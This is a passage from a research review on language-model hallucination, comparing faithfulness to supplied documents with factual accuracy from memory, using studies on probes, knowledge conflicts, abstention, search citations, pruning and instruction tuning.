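The first studies of transfer date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), a Llama 2 model summarised news articles, wrote dialogue replies from a supplied fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the shortest stretches of text that would have to change to make each response faithful. The table gives F1 scores for detecting responses with an error. The guessing column gives the score from labelling responses at random, at whatever rate scores highest.

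| Tested on | Guessing | Trained on one other task | Trained on both other tasks | Trained on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.67 (dialogue), 0.65 (restaurants) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.79 | 0.84 (summaries), 0.81 (restaurants) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.71 | 0.06 (summaries), 0.71 (dialogue) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes don't generalise. That fits the results on restaurant descriptions, where no transferred probe did better than guessing. On news summaries, however, the transferred probes did almost as well as one trained on summaries. The score of 0.06 is also ambiguous. It probably means that the probe flagged almost nothing, which can happen when its outputs shift downwards on a new task, even if they are still higher for errors than for sound claims.

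The probes also transferred poorly between natural errors, which the model made itself, and errors that someone had edited into a text. On news summaries, a probe trained on natural errors had an F1 of 0.75 on other natural errors and 0.17 on edited ones. A probe trained on edited errors scored 0.86 on edited errors and 0.66 on natural ones. Many probe studies use artificial errors because these are easy to make, so their results may not apply to natural errors.

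Later evidence is also mixed. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports that a linear probe for unsupported claims loses little accuracy when moved from one news dataset to another. Dubanowska and colleagues moved several detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and their AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, about chance. Transfer between the tasks within RAGTruth was also near chance. In that test, though, their linear probe scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained on, so there was little signal to transfer.

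### Is there a general truthfulness direction?

Researchers disagree about whether a model has one internal direction that separates true from false outputs across many tasks. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, argue that it has several. They trained a probe on each of ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning, and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were better than chance, but they rarely beat a simple measure based on the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, even though the scoring rule also counted a probe as successful if it got the new task consistently backwards. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of closed-book questions.

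Liu, Chen and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) by training on more varied data. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on that test but averaged 54% elsewhere. They then trained one probe on 41 datasets and tested it on kinds of task absent from its training data, including closed-book questions and news summaries. The table shows the average accuracy on each kind of task for the probe and for asking the model whether the answer is right. Guessing would score 50%.

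| Model | Closed-book, probe | Closed-book, asking | Summaries, probe | Summaries, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 71% | 69% | 74% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 69% | 83% | 57% |
| Llama-2-13B | 73% | 71% | 77% | 79% |

A single direction therefore worked moderately well both with and without a source. This is the best evidence for a shared signal, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the models didn't produce the wrong answers themselves. Liu and colleagues took them from multiple-choice options, created them by swapping details, or had other models write them. The probe may partly detect text that is unusual for the model, and the gap between natural and edited errors shows how much this can matter.

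The other weakness is that a probe trained on both kinds of error can combine unrelated signals. Suppose one direction marks source-based errors with an AUROC of 0.92, and an independent direction marks memory-based errors equally well. A probe that adds the two with equal weight would score about 0.84 on both kinds of error, assuming normally distributed noise, although no single signal marks both. The training data included a task with a supplied source, writing restaurant descriptions from attributes. Showing that one signal marks both kinds of error would require training a probe on only one kind and testing it on the other.

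Varied training data also don't always help. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on all tasks but one and tested them on the remaining task. Performance fell substantially in every case. Combining the directions learned from the other tasks did no better, and the paper concludes that the directions are nearly at right angles.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for school science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions. In two small models, the cosine similarity between any two of the three directions was between −0.15 and 0.15, where 0 is a right angle. But using the direction from the science questions to choose answers in related subjects raised accuracy by 6 to 20 percentage points over choosing the most probable answer. Directions that are nearly at right angles can therefore still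 share useful information. The three directions may also be closer together than measured, since each was estimated from only 50 questions.

How well detectors based on hallucination neurons transfer depends on the tasks chosen. Gao and colleagues trained their detectors on trivia questions. The detectors were 70% to 84% accurate on trivia and 66% to 76% accurate on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, accuracy was 72% to 97% for five models but 43% for the sixth. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) used tasks that differ more from one another, such as moral judgement, financial sentiment and finding flaws in code. Their detectors' average AUROC was 0.78 on the task they were trained on but 0.56 on other tasks.

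Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that different domains involve different neurons. But misjudging the tone of a financial report is a different kind of failure from inventing a fact. Their method also selects somewhat different neurons each time it is run on the same data. The neurons selected in both of two runs made up only 47% of those selected in either. Neither paper trained a detector on errors judged against a supplied document.

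### Detecting invented details in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, studied texts with many claims rather than short answers. They asked models for detailed answers without a source and had Claude 4 Sonnet check the names, dates and citations by searching the web. Claude's labels matched a human's in 84% of 50 cases. They trained linear probes on these labels and some trivia questions, and tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

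| Test | Linear probe (AUROC) | Semantic entropy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Long medical answers | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Trivia questions | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. The mathematics result is the most surprising, because the training data had no mathematics and the wrong solutions need not contain an invented name or date. It suggests a signal of error broader than a failure to recognise a name.

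Transfer also depended on direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, when tested on trivia, probes trained on long answers scored within 0.05 of those trained on trivia. When tested on long answers, probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers. Testing transfer in only one direction can therefore mislead. Obeso and colleagues note that they did not explicitly target contradictions of a supplied source, so their probes may or may not detect an error such as a summary that changes a contract's notice period.

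### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a probe on source-based errors, tested it on memory-based errors, and then done the reverse. *One SPACE to Rule Them All* (2025) reports that factuality and faithfulness involve partly separate and partly shared activity in a 1-billion-parameter model. But its faithfulness data come from a dataset labeled for how parts of a text relate to each other, not for whether a summary keeps to its source.

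The closest existing test may be in the data of Orgad and colleagues. Two of their ten datasets use questions from HotpotQA, one with supporting passages and one without. But they labelled answers as right or wrong, not as supported or unsupported by the passages, so if a model ignored the passage and answered correctly from memory, its answer would be labelled right.

A direct test would ask one model about the same facts with and without a document that states them. Researchers would collect the model's own errors in each condition, train one probe on each kind of error, and test both probes on both kinds. They would also need to measure transfer between two grounded tasks and between two sets of closed-book questions. Probes often fail to transfer between tasks of the same kind, so a failure to transfer from documents to memory would not by itself show that the two kinds of error have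 separate causes. Good transfer within each kind but not between them would be stronger evidence.

The test should also separate "unsupported" from "false". The leaflet calls Sydney the capital of Australia and doesn't name the architect of the Opera House, but we assume the model knows that Canberra is the capital and that Jørn Utzon designed the building. The table shows which claims in a summary would score high, depending on which of three possible signals the probe had found.

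| Claim in the summary | "The document doesn't support this" | "This is false" | "Neither document nor memory supports this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Opera House opened in 1973. | Low | Low | Low |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | Low | High | Low |
| Jørn Utzon designed the Opera House. | High | Low | Low |
| The Opera House has a twin in Melbourne. | High | High | High |

Only the last signal is the general sense of "unsupported" that could link faithfulness to honesty. A model with a perfect version of this signal could still add Utzon's name to the summary and fail a strict grounded test. A dataset in which every unsupported claim is also false can't distinguish the three signals.

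*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) suggests why a probe might transfer only partly. It finds that one signal of truthfulness depends on how information flows from the question to the answer, while another comes from the answer alone. The second kind of signal might help detect false claims in both settings, but it could not show that a true sentence about Utzon contains information that isn't in the leaflet.

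### Signals that don't reach the answer

A shared signal would not guarantee honest answers, because a model can contain information that doesn't determine what it writes. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that a probe rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was small where the model was usually right, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or gave inconsistent ones.

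A similar gap appears when a source is supplied. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) had four models read a document, a question and another model's response. Linear probes on the four models' internal states detected unsupported responses with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. Asking the same four models directly whether any part of the response was unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73. The probes also scored 0.77 to 0.88 within each task, so recognizing which task a response came from can't explain their success.

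This does not prove that the readers "knew" the answer and withheld it, because the probes had learned from 15,090 labelled responses, while the readers had no training for the question they were asked. One reader did worse than chance, which suggests that the question itself worked badly. In tests by Liu and colleagues, asking Llama-2-13B worked about as well as using the probe, so the gap can also be small.

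The readers had not written the responses either, so their internal states can't show whether the writer had doubts. Obeso and colleagues likewise found that probes on one model detect invented details in another model's text almost as well as in the probed model's own text. Such a probe may be useful for checking facts, but the errors it detects are poor evidence that the writer was dishonest.

Developers could make a model abstain whenever a probe's score is high. Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.3-70B on short factual questions. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Making it abstain when the score crossed a threshold raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of its correct answers, much as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

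Most of these experiments used models that answer directly, but many current models reason step by step first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that such reasoning made models more accurate but their remaining errors harder to detect. On one set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 91% to 98%, while the AUROC for detecting its errors from answer probabilities fell from 0.86 to 0.77. In wider tests on closed-book questions and news summaries, detection methods that read internal states worsened more than those that compare repeated answers. The paper did not test methods that need training, such as linear probes, so a shared signal could be either weaker or stronger in a model that reasons before it answers.

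## What do models do when the source is wrong, silent or has to be searched for?

Most grounded tests supply a true document that contains the answer. A model can pass them by reading carefully, which reveals little about what it would do without a document. Three harder situations are more like closed-book questions. The document may be false, so the model has to choose between the text and its memory. The document may not contain the answer. Or the model may have to find its own documents and decide which claims they support.

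### When the document is wrong

Researchers call a disagreement between a supplied source and what a model learned in training a knowledge conflict. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) describes a common way to create one, the entity swap. Researchers take a question whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replace every mention of that answer in the passage with another name or number. For example, a passage on the Sydney Opera House might name Alvar Aalto as the architect instead of Jørn Utzon. The model's answer then shows whether it relied on the passage ("Aalto") or its memory ("Utzon"). Models in 2021 had a strong tendency to answer from memory.

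*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) used whole false passages instead of swapped names. For each of about 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. The tested models were instructed to use only the passage. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage. When given one, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time, although people could find that answer in 95% of the cases sampled.

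By their own definition, Ming and colleagues are right to treat this gap as a failure of faithfulness. But a perfect score would require about 1,000 false answers, nearly all of which GPT-4o has the knowledge to reject. A model that had never learned anything about wood might score higher because it would have no conflicting knowledge to override.

Whether such an answer is also dishonest depends on the request. If a user asks what the passage claims about wood, "it is magnetic" is an accurate report. If the user attaches the passage but wants to know whether wood is magnetic, the same answer is a false statement that the model had reason to doubt. FaithEval instructs the model to use only the passage, so its questions are closer to the first case.

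Later tests that build on this idea can make the difference less clear. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval and gives a passing mark to answers that follow the false passage. *Context-DPO* (2024), which trains models to follow their context, scores the true answer as an error and gives no credit to a response that disputes the passage. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model tested partly for legal work, uses only the parts of FaithEval in which documents lack the answer or contradict each other.

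In *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), by contrast, copying a false document is the error. Wu, Wu and Zou collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. They asked each question without a document, then with one whose answer they had either left alone or altered. They looked at cases where the model's memory was right and the document false, and at cases where the memory was wrong and the document true. A model could easily pass a test with only the first kind by ignoring every document. In the remaining cases in the table, the models gave neither answer.

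| Model | Used a true document over a wrong memory | Used a false document over a right memory | Kept a right memory despite a false document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3 | 79.3% | 52.9% | 20.8% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o used true documents equally often, but GPT-4o adopted false ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did. A grounded test with only accurate documents would not have shown this difference.

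Models were less likely to adopt a document's claim the further it was from the truth. From memory, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, while the correct figure in the document was 30 mg. It answered 30 when given the correct document and 45 when the figure was changed to 45, but it went back to 20 when the figure was changed to 300. Models also followed the document less when they had assigned a high probability to their answer from memory. Something like confidence therefore affects whether a model follows the document, but most of the six models still replaced a right answer with the document's false one more often than they kept it.

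There are good reasons to want a model to follow its document anyway. A contract may set an unusual notice period, a law may have changed since the model was trained, and a novel may have its own geography. In each case, the document is a better guide than the model's memory. If the model follows the document, a user who finds an error can also trace it to the text. Wu and colleagues argue instead that a model should judge whether its document or its memory is more likely to be right. A nurse asking about a dose needs that judgment, but it also lets the model overrule a correct document without telling anyone.

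A model can avoid choosing between the source and its own belief by reporting the conflict, as in "The leaflet gives Sydney as the capital, but the capital is Canberra." That reply represents the source accurately, states what the model believes and lets the user decide which to accept. Few tests reward such a reply. FaithEval's prompt, for example, requires "the exact answer", so a comment on the passage doesn't fit the required format.

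Another part of FaithEval comes closest to testing whether models report conflicts. It has 1,500 questions whose documents contradict each other, for example about the tiger's name in *Life of Pi*, and the prompt tells the model to reply "conflict" if it finds conflicting information. OpenAI's GPT-4 models did so in 89% of cases on average, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models in 6%. The instruction lowered accuracy on ordinary passages from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. The task doesn't require the model to say what it believes, because it can notice that two documents disagree without knowing which is right.

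Outside such tests, sources often disagree without either being false. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), people labeled the disagreements among the top ten Google results for a range of queries. The labels distinguish between complementary information, conflicting opinions and outdated answers. Replying only "conflict" would be a poor answer to many of these queries.

### When the document is silent

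Abstaining when a document lacks the answer is the part of faithfulness most like honesty without a source, because the model has to detect that it lacks support for an answer and report this. For another part of FaithEval, Ming and colleagues took passages from ten question-answering datasets and used a language model to remove the evidence for the answer while keeping the surrounding text. In one example, the passage compares groups of commuters in Dallas in 2015, but the question is about 2009. The prompt includes an instruction to answer "unknown" if the passage has no answer.

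All 18 models scored 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower on these 2,400 questions than on the original passages. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the original questions correctly, close to the best score of 80.1%, but recognised only 7.4% of the passages that lacked the answer. Ming and colleagues found that models that did better on the original passages were not generally better at abstaining, so even within grounded tasks, one kind of faithfulness is a poor predictor of another.

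Those models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 open-weight models by asking each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a minimally changed passage that doesn't. Most of the models answered too readily. The table gives some of the models' averages over four sets of questions.

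| Model | Answered although the passage lacked the answer | Abstained although the passage had it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, not thinking | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Olmo-3-7B has the lowest rate of unsupported answers in the table, but it also declines to answer nearly half of the questions whose answers are in its passage. The two columns are therefore best read together.

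Zhang and colleagues tested 12 Qwen models with and without reasoning before the reply ("thinking" mode), and 10 of them gave more unsupported answers with it. Ming and colleagues had found that asking for step-by-step reasoning helped models recognise when a passage did not contain the answer. However, they told the models to give a brief answer before the reasoning, so the two results do not directly conflict.

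Zhang and colleagues also tested false passages, and the 2026 models still often don't give the answers those passages contain. With true passages, Gemma 4 31B chose correctly between answering and abstaining on both versions of a question in 76% of pairs, and in 71% it also gave the right answer. With false passages, it chose correctly in 70% of pairs but gave the passage's answer in only 35%.

How often a model abstains also depends heavily on its instructions. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object that tests of faithfulness to a supplied text partly measure whether a model obeys an instruction to use only that text. A small test published in September 2026 by Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace for AI agents, illustrates the objection. *Calling the AI bluff* asked 16 current models to extract details from web pages that lacked them, such as the current price from a page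 that gave only an old one. The models invented 20.2% of the missing details when the prompt told them to leave such fields empty and not to guess, and 70.7% when it didn't.

The instruction changed how much the models guessed more than it changed their ranking. Models that guessed least with the instruction also tended to guess least without it (r about 0.76). This suggests that a model's tendency to guess is fairly stable within this one task, although each model was run only once, on about 36 pages.

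### How a document affects abstention

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers with and without a document, which shows how the document affects a model's caution. The questions covered current events and facts that the model must combine from several passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted the documents into sufficient and insufficient. A document is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even a false one. Gemini's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

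| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Part of this fall is appropriate, since many of the documents supplied the answer. But when they didn't, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Gemini's 100% is probably due to the prompt's wording, because a model of its size can answer at least some of the questions.

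Joren and colleagues suggest that any accompanying text makes a model more confident. This is a hypothesis, because they counted abstentions in this comparison and did not measure confidence. Anthropic found that a familiar name can suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining to answer. The hypothesis would fit that finding if a passage about a subject can make the subject familiar in the same way without supplying the missing fact.

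A further experiment suggests that a model's confidence doesn't fully reflect what its document contains. Joren and colleagues first used the model's own estimate of its chance of being right to decide which questions it should decline, then added a second model's verdict on whether the document was sufficient. When the model answered the same number of questions, adding the verdict raised the share of correct answers by up to about 10 percentage points, though it made no difference for one model on one dataset.

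Researchers also disagree about what a model should do when the document lacks the answer but the model has it in memory. When the documents were insufficient, the leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, by guessing between two options, combining a partial clue with memorized knowledge, or recalling the answer. Joren and colleagues count these answers as successes because they want the model to answer whenever document and memory together are enough. Zhang and colleagues count them as "internal knowledge leakage" because their prompt restricts the model to the passage. Stating a remembered fact is honest under either rule, so a high leakage score is not a sign of dishonesty.

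Almost no research has tested whether models that abstain when a document lacks the answer also abstain on closed-book questions. The closest available figures, from Joren and colleagues, are evidence against it. Of the three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most cautious without documents and the least cautious with them. Three models are too few to settle the question, particularly when one of the six figures looks like an artefact of the prompt.

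The missing study would take little extra work, because Zhang and colleagues already have pairs of passages for each question and results for 39 models. They would only have to ask each question a third time with no passage, and set aside the questions that the model can answer from memory. They could then measure the correlation between abstaining when the passage lacks the answer and abstaining when there is no passage.

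### When the model has to search

A model that searches the web must answer from documents it found itself. Search nearly eliminates wrong answers on short factual questions. GPT-5 with thinking and web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of such questions. Some of the reference answers are wrong, so this is close to the highest score possible. HalluHard asks for longer answers on harder subjects. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model then writes two follow-up questions per conversation, each after reading the latest reply.

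Outside programming, the prompt requires a citation for each factual claim. Fan and colleagues then check whether the cited source exists and its details are right (the reference check) and whether it supports the claim (the content check). A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but adds that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

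The judge can read full texts, including PDFs, unlike graders that see only search snippets. Two people also checked more than 120 claims, and the judge agreed with them on 97% of references and 88% of content, so the content figures are less certain. The two people agreed with each other on about 93% of each.

Fan and colleagues ran two of their models both with and without search. We can use their published rates for the research questions to split the claims into three groups: those with a bad reference, those that misreport a real source, and those that are not hallucinated. The share that misreport a real source is the total share of hallucinations minus the share with a bad reference.

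| Model | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported content | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, which are the errors most like the invented court ruling. A model that can look up a title rarely has to invent one. Misreported content was more persistent. It fell by half for Opus but remained at nearly half of all claims for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 compares somewhat better with Opus if we count only claims with a real source, because search gave it many more of those. Among these claims, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

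This doesn't show that Opus reads more faithfully. Fan and colleagues think the difference arose because Opus cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. The models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved, so they may have described papers after seeing only a summary. Attributing a detail to a paper one hasn't read is closer to bluffing than to misreading, though a grader would record it as a failure of grounding.

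Search helped in some fields but not others. The table gives the share of hallucinated claims. For programming, it gives the share of replies with an invented package, function or installation command.

| Field | GPT-5.2 thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
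| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus on programming. Both differences are small enough to be chance, given at most 1,500 claims or 600 replies in each cell. They show that search can fail to help, but they aren't evidence that it makes models less reliable.

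On average, GPT-5.2 made fewer unsupported claims from memory, but Opus made fewer with search. Someone who chose between them by their results in one setting would have picked the less reliable model for the other.

In longer conversations, a model's earlier replies become part of its context. In the fields that require citations, hallucinations became more common in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first reply appeared again. A model that repeats a reference it invented is being faithful to a false context. In programming, hallucinations became less common in later turns, perhaps because the follow-up questions narrowed the task.

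Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions without search to see when they would abstain. Some questions were about invented artworks and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. Models abstained more often on the invented items and made up details more often about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a few mentions of a subject in the training data can prompt a model to guess without providing enough information for a correct answer.

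GPT-5.2 abstained more on the obscure items with thinking than without, while DeepSeek's models abstained less. So thinking can make a model more cautious when it answers from memory, although it made most of the Qwen models less cautious when they were given a passage that didn't contain the answer. These results come from different models, so they don't establish that thinking affects the two settings differently.

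The pattern matters for search because a model that can choose when to search must first detect that it needs to. Models are least likely to detect gaps in their knowledge when the subject is real but obscure, which is also when a search would help most.

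## Does training that improves one improve the other?

Researchers can study the link more directly by changing one thing in a model and testing it both with and without a document than by comparing finished models. If a general restraint limits unsupported claims, strengthening it in one setting should also reduce them in the other. If the document and the model's memory compete, making the model rely more on one should weaken the influence of the other. But many of these experiments test only one setting, and most that test both measure knowledge rather than honesty.

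### Removing weights

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less computation to run. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) pruned half the weights from five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised news, legal terms and medical abstracts, and three automatic measures scored how well the source supported each summary. In 284 of 300 comparisons, the source supported the pruned models' summaries significantly better than the original models' summaries.

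People also compared the original and pruned models' summaries of 100 news articles. With Llama-2-7B, they found more unsupported content in the original model's summary in 31 pairs and in the pruned model's in 14. With Mistral 7B the counts were 12 and 10, a difference that could easily be chance. But the pruned Llama's summary left out more crucial information than the original's in 18 pairs, and less in 5.

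Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes knowledge and so forces the model to rely on the source. Summaries from heavily pruned models share more words with the article. But more copying can't be the whole explanation, because in the Llama models this overlap fell until about 30% of the weights had been removed, while the measured risk of hallucination was already falling.

They did not test what the pruned models could still recall. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, using other models and one of the same pruning methods. The table shows how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

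| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | 30% to 40% |
| Questions with a passage that contains the answer | 50% to 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contains a false answer | 70% |

A model with half its weights removed can probably recall fewer facts but can still find an answer in a passage. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern. The two studies suggest that pruning can make a model more faithful to a source while reducing the number of facts it can recall. Neither study measured abstention, so they don't show whether a pruned model abstains when it can no longer recall a fact.

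Truthfulness tests on pruned models need careful interpretation. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) reports that removing half of a model's weights lowers its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Pruning also reduces how accurately probes of the model's internal state can distinguish true statements from false ones, from 93% to between 82% and 86%.

*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that pruning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised its score on one version of TruthfulQA from 38% to 47%, while lowering its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 31% to 26%. That version of TruthfulQA measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers in a list. A model that spread its probability evenly over three true and three false answers would score 50% without telling them apart. When the model had to pick the single best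 answer, its score barely moved, from 23.4% to 23.8%. The paper therefore attributes the rise to the scoring method, not to greater truthfulness.

### Instruction tuning

On the Hallucinations Leaderboard, tuning a model to follow instructions sometimes moved faithfulness and factuality in opposite directions. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B repeatedly during tuning, which shows when the change happens. They showed the models passages that contradict well-known facts, such as one implying that the capital of France is Lyon, and counted how often the models gave the passage's answer.

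For Llama-2-7B, this share rose from 30% to 60% early in tuning and then fell to about 35%. The model's average on four standard tests, including MMLU and SQuAD, which asks questions about accurate passages, kept rising long after the drop began. So the model followed false passages less often while its general performance improved. An average over four tests is only weak evidence about recall, and none of the four measures abstention.

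Goyal and colleagues trace the reversal to two kinds of training example. Suppose a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The model can't answer without the passage. If the passage and question are about Einstein instead, the model may be able to answer from memory. Early in tuning, the model makes larger errors on examples like Emmy's, so they dominate the training signal and the model learns to use the passage. After that, examples like Einstein's dominate, and the model can reduce its remaining error by relying on memory.

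They also prove that this happens in a one-layer model under simplifying assumptions. They define

M = p(passage's answer) / (p(passage's answer) + p(remembered answer))

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. M rises after the first training step and falls after the second.

Experiments on Llama-2-7B support this explanation. Removing examples about countries and capitals didn't prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so the model wasn't simply memorising the tested facts. Keeping only examples that came with a passage didn't prevent it either. But when the researchers removed the quarter of the examples that the model found easiest without the passage, the decline almost disappeared, though the model did somewhat worse on the standard tests.

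Another remedy was to add false passages to the tuning data. This made the model follow similar false passages more often but didn't help with a different task, completing altered quotations. It also lowered accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, from 76% to 62%, because it discouraged answers that agree with the facts.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, find that tuned models use supplied text less well when the input is in the chat format. The models may therefore keep the ability to use supplied text after tuning but not use it in conversation. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%, so training for faithfulness can harm something other than knowledge or honesty.

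### Making a model rely on its document

If memory interferes with reading, weakening memory should make a model more faithful. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified eight feed-forward layers in Llama-3-8B that were more active when the model contradicted a passage. They switched off these layers' activity and then trained the model to prefer the passage. The main test used questions that the model consistently answered wrongly from memory, each with an accurate passage.

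Averaged over six sets of questions, the share of answers that matched the passage rose from 63.4% to 69.5%, and the share that matched the wrong memory fell from 10.9% to 6.2%. Training without the muting did nearly as well, at 69.5% and 7.0%. On one set of questions with false passages, the share matching the passage rose from 26% to 81%, so the model also became far easier to mislead.

The training objective gives the model a reason to forget. One part of the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

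loss = max(0, γ − log P(answer | question, passage) + log P(answer | question))

where γ is the margin by which the passage should raise the log-probability of the right answer. The model can reduce this loss by making the right answer more likely with the passage, or less likely without it. Suppose the probability is 80% with the passage and 10% without. Raising the 80% to 100% reduces the loss by at most 0.22, but lowering the 10% to 1% can reduce it by up to 2.3.

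As this would suggest, right answers became extremely unlikely when Huang and colleagues withheld the passage. But the model had already answered all these questions wrongly from memory, so the result doesn't show how many known facts it lost. It also doesn't show whether the model would abstain or guess, and the objective doesn't reward it for saying "I don't know".

Other methods leave the weights alone and change how the model chooses each word. Context-aware decoding compares the model's predictions with and without the document and amplifies the difference. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, instead raise the score of tokens that appear in the source. In one version of their method the increase is

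boost = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × D

where D is the divergence between the predictions with and without the document. It runs from 0, when the document makes no difference, to 1. The table compares accuracy for Llama-2-13B when the passage agrees with the model's memory and when it contradicts it. Token-aware boosting is a version that also favours the source words most relevant at each step.

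| Method | Passage agrees with memory | Passage contradicts memory |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 47.9% | 44.9% |
| Adaptive context-aware decoding | 39.7% | 74.2% |
| Token-aware boosting | 64.0% | 11.1% |

The method that best overrides memory performs worst of the three when memory and document agree. A gain on one grounded test doesn't guarantee a gain on another, let alone on a closed-book test.

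All of these tests supply a text. The methods boost words from the source or amplify the difference it makes to the model's output, so without a source they should leave the model's answers unchanged. A developer could therefore use such a method to raise a model's grounded score without changing its closed-book answers.

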